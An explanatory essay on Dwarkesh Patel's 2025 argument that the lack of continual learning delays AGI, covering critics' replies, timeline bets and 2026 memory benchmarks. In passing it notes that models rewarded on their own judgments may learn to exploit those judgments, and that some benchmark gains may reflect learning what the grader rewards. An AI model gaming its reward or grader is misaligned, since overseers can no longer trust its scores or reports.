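# Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay on continual learning and AGI timelines

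## What the essay argued and forecast

*Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) is an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long, heavily researched interviews, many of them with people who build AI systems. He published it on his website on 2 June 2025, with the subtitle "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck", and released an audio version on the podcast on 3 July. He had nearly a million YouTube subscribers that month, according to another podcast, Uncapped (2025). On Twitter he described the essay more mildly than its title suggests, saying it explained why he had "slightly longer timelines to AGI than many of my guests" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*).

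Patel argued that the AI systems of mid-2025 were worth much less to employers than their abilities suggested, because they could not learn a job by doing it. He expected that to change, with enormous effects. His guests' timelines, or forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, had ranged from two years to twenty. The essay does not define AGI, but by December 2025 Patel was using the term for AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. That definition fits the June essay well enough, which is almost entirely about office work.

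### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model (LLM) is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model goes through a huge body of text and repeatedly assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described this on Patel's podcast as a very dense reward, because every token yields some signal. Much of the essay is a reply to that interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 22 May 2025.

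Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This feedback carries much less information than in the earlier stage, since a whole game of chess may yield only a win or a loss. To teach a skill this way, engineers build an RL environment, a practice setting with tasks and automatic scoring. Sholto Douglas, Bricken's colleague and fellow guest, said in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that RL had been conclusively shown to work only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Fine-tuning is any further training, by RL or otherwise, that changes the weights of an already trained model.

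A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever a user types goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Examples and corrections there change the model's answers, which researchers call in-context learning. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) objects to the name because the adaptation is temporary and leaves the model's internal parameters unchanged, so the model hasn't learned anything in the ordinary sense. Patel says models lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements at a job through experience, without losing earlier knowledge. He also calls it "online" or "continuous" learning.

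### The argument from the workplace

Patel begins by disputing a claim he had often heard, that even if all AI progress stopped, the existing systems would still transform the economy more than the internet did. He argues that America's largest companies had not already rebuilt their work around LLMs because the models lack some fundamental capabilities, which makes it "genuinely hard" to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them. He rejects the explanation that the companies' managers are slow, which a believer in the claim might offer.

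Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they repeat a task, rather than because of their raw intelligence. This makes a new employee far more useful after some months than on her first day. An LLM may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but it does not improve with practice. The user can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start of every session, but in Patel's experience this produces nothing close to the improvement he sees in people.

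He illustrates the point with the example of learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In Patel's example, each student instead gets a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and fails, so the teacher refines them for the student after that. Patel says no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, yet users have no other way to teach an LLM.

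In the analogy, each student represents a fresh session and the notes represent the prompt. The teacher learns a good deal and the notes improve, but no student carries what they learned from one attempt into another. Patel uses this to argue that, however talented the students are, even polished instructions cannot replace practice by a learner who retains what the practice taught. The analogy assumes that office work is like playing an instrument, in that skilled workers know much that they could not write down. This is obviously true of breath control but less obviously true of tidying up a transcript. An LLM also comes to its instructions with far more background knowledge than a beginner brings to the saxophone.

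Patel concedes that something like learning happens within a session. When he writes an essay with an LLM, passage by passage, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph from scratch, tells the model bluntly that its version was poor, and shows it his own. Its suggestions for the next paragraph become good, but the model loses this improvement when the session ends.

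One remedy is to keep the session going. When a session grows long, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, replaces the history with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Patel doubts that a summary can hold what he calls "rich tacit experience", at least outside software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. Even in software engineering, he found that after compaction Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to reach, because the summary left out the reason for it.

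Fine-tuning by RL changes the weights, so it avoids the problem of forgetting, but Patel objects that someone has to set it up skill by skill. His video editors became very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience responded to and what excited Patel, and improving their own routines, without anyone building a practice environment for each subtask. He imagines a smarter model that turns general feedback into its own checkable exercises, perhaps even a whole environment for practicing what it does badly. He thinks this sounds "really hard" and is unsure how well it would carry over to different kinds of work. He sees no obvious way to fit continual learning into the kind of model that LLMs are, so he finds it hard to imagine how anyone would do so within a few years.

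Patel's guests had already partly agreed with him when he interviewed them. Douglas said there was no evidence that models learned as much from each example as people do (sample efficiency). He also said that a training loop built around the podcast would probably make the models superb at whatever Patel wanted, but that users did not yet have a way to start one. He and Patel disagreed about how long these limits would last. Douglas expected models to begin learning on the job within a year or two, and thought the obstacles were more social than technical.

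### What a hundred hours can show

Patel's evidence comes from his own podcast business, for which he estimates he had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools. He wanted the tools to make automatic transcripts read as if a person had edited them, pick out clips worth posting, and help him write essays. All three are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model better than almost anything else. He rates the models 5 out of 10 on these tasks. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model at the time, could "technically" do the transcripts, but he still paid a person to do them.

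Patel's evidence is his own scoring of a handful of tasks, with no record of the trials and no second judge. It does count against the theory that slow managers are holding back AI adoption, because he was enthusiastic, needed nobody's approval, tried for a long time and still went on hiring people. It is much weaker evidence about large companies. A podcaster's tasks depend heavily on taste, which employees absorb over months, and AI may fail at other work for other reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested as much in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site.

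The rating by itself also doesn't show that the tools lack continual learning. A tool could score 5 out of 10 because it forgets or because it was never good enough. The essay-writing anecdote is stronger evidence, since the same model with the same weights went from bad suggestions to good ones after one correction. In that case, at least, the model had the ability but had trouble retaining it.

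### How many jobs would go

Patel therefore thinks that if AI progress stopped completely in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Models would still automate many tasks tolerably well, but he thinks they could not hold a job at a firm because they cannot build up context.

Patel contrasts this with a claim by Bricken, who had said that even if progress stalled and models lacked general intelligence, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because they are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. Bricken added that this would hold even if someone had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, saying that existing algorithms would suffice given enough of the right data, and that the cost of collecting it was trivial compared with the salaries at stake. Without assuming a stall, Douglas thought an AI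 able to step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and close to certain within five.

The two sides mean slightly different things by a stall. Bricken and Douglas mean that algorithms stop improving while companies keep collecting data and training on it. Patel's 25% applies to a halt "today", and he sets no date by which the jobs would be gone. But he addresses their version in the same passage, and says that more data without continual learning would leave white-collar work in much the same position. So they still disagree about whether a job is a long list of tasks that a company could train for in advance, or whether an important part of it is what a worker can learn only on the job.

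### One model in every job

The same reasoning leads Patel to expect a great deal from AI in the longer run. When a person learns a trade, the knowledge stays with that person, but copies of a model could work as accountants, editors and programmers at the same time. If each copy learned on the job, the model's maker could combine what they had all learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy.

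Patel calls this "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems do AI research, with each generation designing a more capable successor. In Patel's version, a model that could learn online might rapidly become a superintelligence for practical purposes from the accumulated experience of its copies, without any further improvement in its algorithms. Douglas had gone further in the interview, saying that this would hold even if the models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people.

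Patel expected the public to see a half-working form of continual learning before one that matched a human's, because AI companies have every reason to release an advance early. He therefore thought he would have plenty of warning.

### Taxes by 2028

The other obstacle in the essay is computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary software and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Patel reports that Douglas and Bricken forecast reliable computer use by the end of 2026. By then, a user should be able to ask an AI to do their taxes, and it would search their email, Slack messages and Amazon orders, write to people for missing invoices, sort out the business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the form to the IRS.

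The two men were more guarded than the essay suggests. Douglas thought that by May 2026 an AI could probably click through a tax program, but could not do the whole job "with a high degree of trust". For the end of 2026, he was certain that AI could handle receipts and company expense reports, and he said it would do the full tax return "if someone cares about it", meaning if a lab put some RL into interpreting the tax code correctly. He guessed that one person could solve the problem in a month. Patel complained at the time that this was not a real prediction, and his essay leaves out the condition.

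Patel gives three reasons for betting against the forecast. As tasks get longer, so does each attempt in training. An AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, and it has to process images and video throughout, which takes more computing power than text. Training data is also scarce, because no collection of recorded computer use compares to the vast stock of internet writing used for pre-training. Borrowing a comparison from the company Mechanize, Patel likens this to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. He concedes that what models learn from text may carry over to computer interfaces, or that models could write millions of interfaces to practice on, but he had seen no public evidence that they had come to need less data.

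His remaining reason is that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. Using RL to train a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds easy once described, but by his count two years passed between the launches of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. Computer use looked to him like a messier problem with less data. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and programming, except that feedback is harder to set up for computer use, and said the labs had simply put their people on coding first.

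Patel then names the dates at which he would take an even bet:

| Date | What an AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Do the taxes of Patel's small business end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes chasing receipts on different websites, finding missing pieces, emailing people for invoices, filling out the form and sending it to the IRS |
| 2032 | Pick up any kind of white-collar work by doing it, "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" would |

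Patel based his date for taxes on an analogy with language models. He thought computer use in 2025 was at the GPT-2 stage, and that preparing a small firm's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4. Language models took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Computer use has less data and sparser rewards, but also more computing power and more researchers, so the differences might even out. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no system that could complete a complicated week-long project.

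Patel's example for 2032 is an AI video editor that, after six months, should understand his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would after the same time. He did not know how to get there, and argued only that seven years is a long time in this field, since GPT-1 had just come out seven years before he wrote. The tax bet would be fairly easy to settle by checking whether the form was filed correctly. The bet on learning would be much harder to settle, because "organically" has no agreed test and "any white collar work" is so strict that Patel's sceptical side would win if AI fell short in a single profession.

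### "This decade or bust"

Patel admits that seven years is a short wait for a transformation of the economy. He describes his timelines as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The probability per year rises to an early peak and then declines slowly, so the median date is later than the most likely one. He gives no figure for the spread. If, for illustration, the median wait were seven years and the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1, the probability would peak at about 9% a year around the start of 2028, then fall to 6% by 2032 and 2% by 2040.

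Patel expects a sharper drop than that because of limits on computing power. The amount used to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade, a rate that multiplies it by about a thousand every five years. He doubts that chip production, electricity or the share of national income available for training could sustain this growth past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning, the approach behind all these systems. So, he writes, "the yearly probability of AGI craters". He shortens the argument to "this decade or bust", a phrase that Douglas traced in the interview to a section of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

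Patel thought life might remain fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s if progress was slower than both his bets, but he did not rule out fast progress. He thought the models he criticised did reason, and he called the one inside Claude Code a "baby general intelligence". His probability distributions were very wide, and he thought a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, one whose aims conflict with ours, was plausible enough that people should be preparing for it.

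## The replies, and Patel's answer to them

Few of the people who answered Patel disputed that language models forget what users teach them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The argument was mostly about how much the problem mattered and how long it would last. Some critics thought existing methods could make up for it, or that a solution would come well before 2032. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thought LLMs were the wrong place to start.

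### Doing more with existing models

Mowshowitz replied to Patel's saxophone analogy that the user of an LLM can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as he likes. The teacher's notes can run to millions of tokens, and the student can look up far more when needed. The user can also write software tools, or split the work among several copies with different instructions. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly.

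The retries make teaching more like a controlled experiment. A teacher who gets a new student each time can't easily tell whether the notes or the student caused an improvement, but someone working with an LLM can change one instruction and run the task again. But the user still has to judge each attempt and work out what to change, which is much of the work Patel wanted to hand over.

Mowshowitz thought Patel's trouble with essay-writing was a matter of skill. If a few paragraphs taught the model Patel's style, Patel could collect examples of his corrections and load them at the start of every session. Mowshowitz also suggested adding a code comment to explain why the optimisation that Claude Code kept undoing was there, though he didn't know whether this worked yet. These are good answers to Patel's two most specific complaints, but they help only with lessons that someone has noticed and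 can write down or illustrate.

Mowshowitz also thought Patel underestimated how much it takes to train people. Many employees take years to become worth their pay, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Patel's hundred hours are very little by comparison. Mowshowitz argued that a company could get much further by investing heavily in a model for one narrow job, and that this would become more worthwhile if general progress stalled. He also expected firms to reorganise their work around what the models could do, so he rejected Patel's view that a stall would leave most office work unchanged.

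Mowshowitz didn't share Patel's worry about long attempts at tax work, because he thought almost any such job could be broken into small steps and each one checked separately. He also didn't think human accountants set a high standard, since a prestigious firm had once left city tax off his return. He was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doesn't think models need to learn as people do. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he compares Patel's complaint with the claim that models don't reason, since both assume AI has to work the way people do. He writes that the AI industry is trying to get from the Wright brothers' invention to the 737 as quickly as possible, and is no longer trying to build a bird. He expects simply scaling up existing systems to produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning.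 He also questions whether AI needs to replace workers outright when it could help them.

Lambert and Patel agree more than Lambert's title suggests. Patel's 2032 bet doesn't depend on whether an AI stores its understanding of a job in its weights or in a very long set of notes. The two disagree about whether larger models with more context will gain that understanding.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that broad training and in-context learning could be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He estimated that a million tokens of context hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. In his example, an AI video editor would look through Patel's old interviews, the history of edits and viewers' comments, question the staff, and use what it learned to do the job. He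 gave roughly even odds that this would happen within one to three years. He also saw a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two, but thought AI could earn trillions of dollars without that ability.

Amodei's main example was programming, where he said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among users' main complaints. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view that if a model can read in one session what takes a new engineer six months to absorb, context can replace that part of on-the-job learning. How far this extends to other work depends on how much of their knowledge employees have written down. Patel's own tasks were all text, and he now rated the models about 7 out of 10 at choosing clips, but he still found no way to help them improve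 at these tasks.

These proposals also require context windows big enough to hold months of work. In July 2025 Patel thought a billion tokens implausible, according to *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025), a summary of his interview with the technology show TBPN. A standard LLM compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the context length. Going from 2 million tokens to a billion would multiply it by 250,000. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel put the memory that the LLM Llama 3 needs for each token of context at 320 kilobytes. At that rate, a billion tokens would need 320 terabytes.

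Patel also told Amodei that context windows had barely grown in about two years and that models handled very long ones badly. Amodei called this an engineering problem, and said models get worse when a company trains them on shorter contexts than it later lets people use. In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, the research group Epoch AI describes much faster growth in context length than Patel did, at 30-fold a year, which would take models from 2 million tokens to a billion in under two years. But it expects contexts that long to be very slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

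### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, and his median date for "things going crazy" was also about 2032. But in his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he rejected Patel's claim that RL differs in kind from human learning. He thinks people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. The feedback can come from a colleague or from their own judgment of the result, and he thinks an AI could train on both kinds.

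A model would learn less well than a person for two reasons. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them based on those judgments, because they may learn to exploit the mistakes. They also learn less from each example, which matters most when feedback is rare. Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree and thought both were shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably be enough, but that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

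He then considers what would happen if models caught up with people in sample efficiency. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in June 2025 he expected AI companies to be using 10²⁷ for a training run soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

A single training run would therefore use as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each example as the best human learners do, and used about as much computation as a brain, a company could give it thousands of lifetimes of learning at once. Greenblatt concludes that this would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI. So if AI systems learn on the job but are not yet vastly superhuman, they either still learn less from each example than people do or need much more computation per example.

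The estimate for the brain is rough, but the argument can hold even if the error is large. If a lifetime took a hundred times more computation, the training run would still cover 33 lifetimes. A more serious objection is that the comparison leaves out evolution. Amodei pointed out to Patel that LLMs start from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, so training also has to produce some of what evolution gave the brain. The company would also need thousands of lifetimes' worth of useful experience for the model to learn from.

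Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. He thought it could compensate for poor sample efficiency with practice environments, huge amounts of computation and far more data than any person sees. He said that if efficient learning needs a lot of computation, the superintelligence Patel expected from pooled experience might take longer.

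Patel became more open to existing methods in October 2025. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a video he made after talking to Sutton, he suggested that a model could use fine-tuning as a tool when a problem was too big for its context window, with RL rewarding it for teaching itself well. He said he wouldn't be surprised if techniques like this "basically replicate" continual learning. He reasoned that in-context learning had emerged without anyone designing it, because training rewarded models for handling long sequences. He was still agnostic, and researchers had told him that the simplest version, fine-tuning on everything the model observes, didn't work very well.

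### How soon a solution might come

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, said his only serious disagreement with the essay was about when continual learning would arrive. He gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected a "superhuman coder" in early 2028, at about the time an AI could do Patel's taxes. The coder would speed up the search for better algorithms, and the search would go faster still once AI was doing all the research. An advance that otherwise seemed likely in 2032 would then come later in 2028.

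For this to work, AI would have to fit about four years of ordinary progress into less than one. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work at AI companies by 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. That was still far from a fourfold speed-up. *AI 2027* also includes a more gradual route, in which a company fine-tunes its model weekly and eventually daily, partly on data from the model's own work. Kokotajlo called this "janky", but it could begin without any new discovery.

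Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought longer timelines were quite likely but expected this limit to last only "until one day someone discovers a magic trick". His example was the RL that produced reasoning models such as o1. Mowshowitz said that most of the two years Patel had counted before o1's release went on having the idea and committing to it, and that building it took about four months once OpenAI knew it worked. If so, a solution to continual learning could arrive with little warning, but this doesn't help much in predicting the year.

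### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to mimic people when they should be learning from their own experience (*Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*). To learn during ordinary life, an agent needs to be able to tell from the consequences whether it did the right thing. Sutton argued that an LLM has no goal in the outside world, and so has no standard for judging one reply better than another. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will respond. Sutton answered that the model doesn't change when the prediction is wrong.

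He wants agents to learn throughout their lives from what they sense, what they do and what rewards follow. Such an agent would have a value function, which predicts how well things will go in the long run. If it captures a piece in chess, its predicted chance of winning rises, and this immediately reinforces the move. In temporal-difference learning, the method Sutton invented for this, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) of the value of a situation s in proportion to

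r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Patel asked whether rewards could carry enough information to teach an agent everything an employee learns about a company. Sutton said the agent would also use everything it observes to learn a model of how the world responds to its actions.

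Sutton's "big world hypothesis" gives a reason for Patel's view that workers must learn on the job. The world is too large to teach an agent in advance about the particular people it will work with and what they like. But Sutton rejected Patel's suggestion that researchers could start with an LLM and add learning from experience. He said researchers who rely on human knowledge tend to get locked into it and then lose out to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, and now describes LLMs as about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

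In his October video, Patel replied that imitation and experience work well together. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero did better without them. LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through RL, but nobody knew how to do this without first training them on human text. Patel borrowed Sutskever's comparison of this text to fossil fuels, arguing that a limited resource can still get you to the next stage. He expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that worked more the way Sutton wanted.

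Patel did agree with Sutton that LLMs learn little from RL. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, even when the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long. If the model passes only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in October 2025 that useful agents would take about a decade. He based the estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field. Continual learning was one of several things he thought existing agents lacked, along with intelligence and computer use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Karpathy was setting a high standard, since by an agent he meant something you could hire like an employee or an intern. Willison, who used a different definition, had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents.

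Karpathy disagreed with Sutton about how to start building agents. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but the project came too early, because a system clicking at random almost never earned a reward. He thinks such agents need a language model first. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that lets a zebra run minutes after birth. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning and very little knowledge. Karpathy replied that pre-training provides both knowledge and a way of learning, and that models might do better with some of the knowledge removed.

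### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December, Patel answered the people who expected AGI soon. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers for RL environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with short timelines, since people don't have to practise in advance every program they might ever use. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training these skills beforehand, and if they won't, AGI isn't near.

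One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel agreed that this made sense for common tools such as browsers, but he thought people underestimated how much of a job depends on a particular company and situation. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning and that "we could easily train for that". Patel didn't doubt it, but he thought it would never be worth building a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as reading slides prepared one lab's way, when a person can learn these things from ordinary feedback.

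This is a strong argument against having engineers train models by hand for every task. It is weaker against a model that can set up its own training or learn the task from a few labelled slides in its context window. Patel had acknowledged in October that something like a model setting up its own training might work.

Another objection is that companies need all this RL only to build an AI researcher, and that a million copies of it could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel compared this to the joke about losing money on every sale but making it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. He also saw no reason to teach a model to use PowerPoint like a consultant if the aim was to automate AI research, and took such training as a sign that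 the companies expected models to remain poor at learning on the job.

Patel's comparison with children isn't conclusive, because an inventor can build an ability into a machine without having it. His argument is stronger as a claim about research, which may itself require learning from months of failed experiments. Greenblatt would answer that AI can make up for slow learning with vast numbers of attempts. That is most plausible where experiments are inexpensive and computers can score the results, as they can in much of AI research. AI companies also need revenue, so teaching a model to use PowerPoint is worthwhile if the skill pays for its training within a year, even if models will soon be able to learn it by themselves.

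### Is there a way out?

Patel's two cases, that models will or won't soon learn on the job, cover every possibility, but neither of his conclusions has to follow. Even if models will soon learn on the job, training them on many skills now may be how they get there. Amodei told Patel that this was the purpose of Anthropic's RL environments. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised badly, but GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to handle things it hadn't seen. Amodei expected RL to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widened. On this view, teaching a model Excel is useful even if nobody uses the model for spreadsheets, because it widens that range.

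AGI could be near even if models won't soon learn on the job, provided Amodei is right that broad training and long contexts are enough. Kokotajlo's argument gives another reason it could be near, which is that automated researchers could soon make a discovery that would otherwise take much longer.

Patel also says in the same essay that continual learning comes in degrees. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. In the meantime, models could learn some things on the job and still benefit from training on others, so the companies' spending on RL environments is only weak evidence about when AGI will come. Better evidence would be whether models trained in more of these environments learn unfamiliar work faster, with no further training.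 Amodei's account predicts that they will, while Patel's suggests that each new kind of work will need more training in such environments.

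## Whether AI systems now improve with experience

Patel based his claim that LLMs don't get better with practice mainly on his own experience using them. In 2026 several research groups tested the claim by giving AI systems long series of related tasks and checking whether the early tasks helped with the later ones. The early tasks usually helped, but unevenly, and some systems did worse because of what they remembered.

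A system can learn after its release in two ways. It can save what it learns outside the model's weights, for example in a record of earlier sessions, a file of notes, or written procedures, which developers call skills. The harness, the software that runs the model, then puts some of this back into the context window when the model needs it. The other way is to continue training the model, which changes its weights. The main tests of 2026 cover only the first way, which products such as Claude Code also use for memory.

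### Separating learning from ability

A system can do well on a series of tasks without learning from them if its model was already good at them. To separate learning from initial ability, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) ran every system twice on the same problems, once letting it carry over any information from one problem to the next and once wiping its memory after each problem.

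The benchmark, released in June, covers six kinds of work: fixing software, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival from clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each is a series of tasks with hidden regularities that a model couldn't have learned in training, and two or three experts in each field checked that practice should help. In the database series, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews stored under deliberately obscure table and column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

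The main measure of learning is the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

Suppose a system uses an average of 12 of its 15 queries without memory, saving 20% of its budget, and 9 with memory, saving 40%. If the maximum saving is 100%, its gain is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 25%. A stronger system that saves 60% without memory and 70% with it would also have a gain of 25%, because each system achieves a quarter of the improvement possible for it.

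The best system gained 25.4% and was also one of the simplest. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its earlier work in the context window. The table compares other memory methods for the two most widely tested models.

| Model | How the system remembers | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $39 |
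| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model keeps itself | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves up to ten stored memories at each step | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with compaction | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model keeps itself | 7.8% | $14 |

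The small differences in this table mean little, since the margin of error is 3.6 points for the top system and 9.1 for GPT-5.4 with its full history. The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has slightly different figures. Claude Code ties with the full history at 24.1% in one comparison, and Mem0 beats the full history by 22.4% to 18.9% in another. In late November the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, so it had no results for newer models. The safest conclusion is that special memory systems gave no clear advantage over keeping everything in context, and that some were much worse.

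A gain of 25% refutes the strongest version of Patel's claim, that models don't improve with practice at all, but it is an average of very different results. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 44% in the database series. On the clinical studies, every system scored close to zero with or without memory, although the experts thought the patterns were learnable. The average also doesn't show how well AI learns compared with people, because the maximum is typically a perfect score, which people might not reach either. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

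### When memory does harm

Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 points at poker with no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 with its own notepad. Asawa and colleagues found that stored experience often hurt performance because systems generalised too readily from a few cases or kept relying on information that had become false. In the database series, systems often kept an early mistaken idea about the data even after repeated feedback that their answers were wrong.

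They also made the opposite mistake and reacted too strongly to the latest result. In the sales series, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. When its overall score dropped slightly, it decided it had now underestimated demand and forecast that sales would grow 16% a year to 580. A person who had seen both results would probably have tried something in between.

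Parth Asawa, the Berkeley PhD student who led the project, gave another example in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Around the fifteenth clinical study, a model dismissed some definitions because it attributed them to a different set of studies that did not exist. Asawa suspects that memory files can make adaptation harder because a model may be too confident in what it has already written down, though he says this is only an intuition.

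A useful memory has to preserve old lessons and also let new ones replace them. The researchers measured how well a system preserved old lessons by how much its memory helped on the first problem after a change, before it had any feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on this measure but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted quickly, but almost none of its gain carried over to the new conditions. Patel's human editors can both retain old lessons and adapt, which is part of what makes them valuable.

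The series are also short compared with a job, with 12 to 120 problems each. Asawa doesn't know whether keeping the full history would still work over hundreds or thousands of problems. The benchmark therefore can't settle Patel's disagreement with Amodei about whether a long context can replace months of work.

### Tests with professional tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer series, with 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task the agent received feedback and could write or revise a skill for later use. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better when they worked through the tasks in order than when they started afresh on each one.

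The skills contributed surprisingly little. The average score across two models and three fields rose from 0.47 without memory to 0.57 with it, whether the agent maintained a library of skills or just kept its history and feedback. That is a gain of about 19% by the formula Asawa and colleagues used, close to what they found with different tasks. Skills did help when a task called for a repeatable procedure or a precisely formatted answer. Some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader rewards, since GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of exact matches in healthcare rose from 32% to 86%. Learning what an evaluator expects is useful at work too, but it is a small part of learning a profession.

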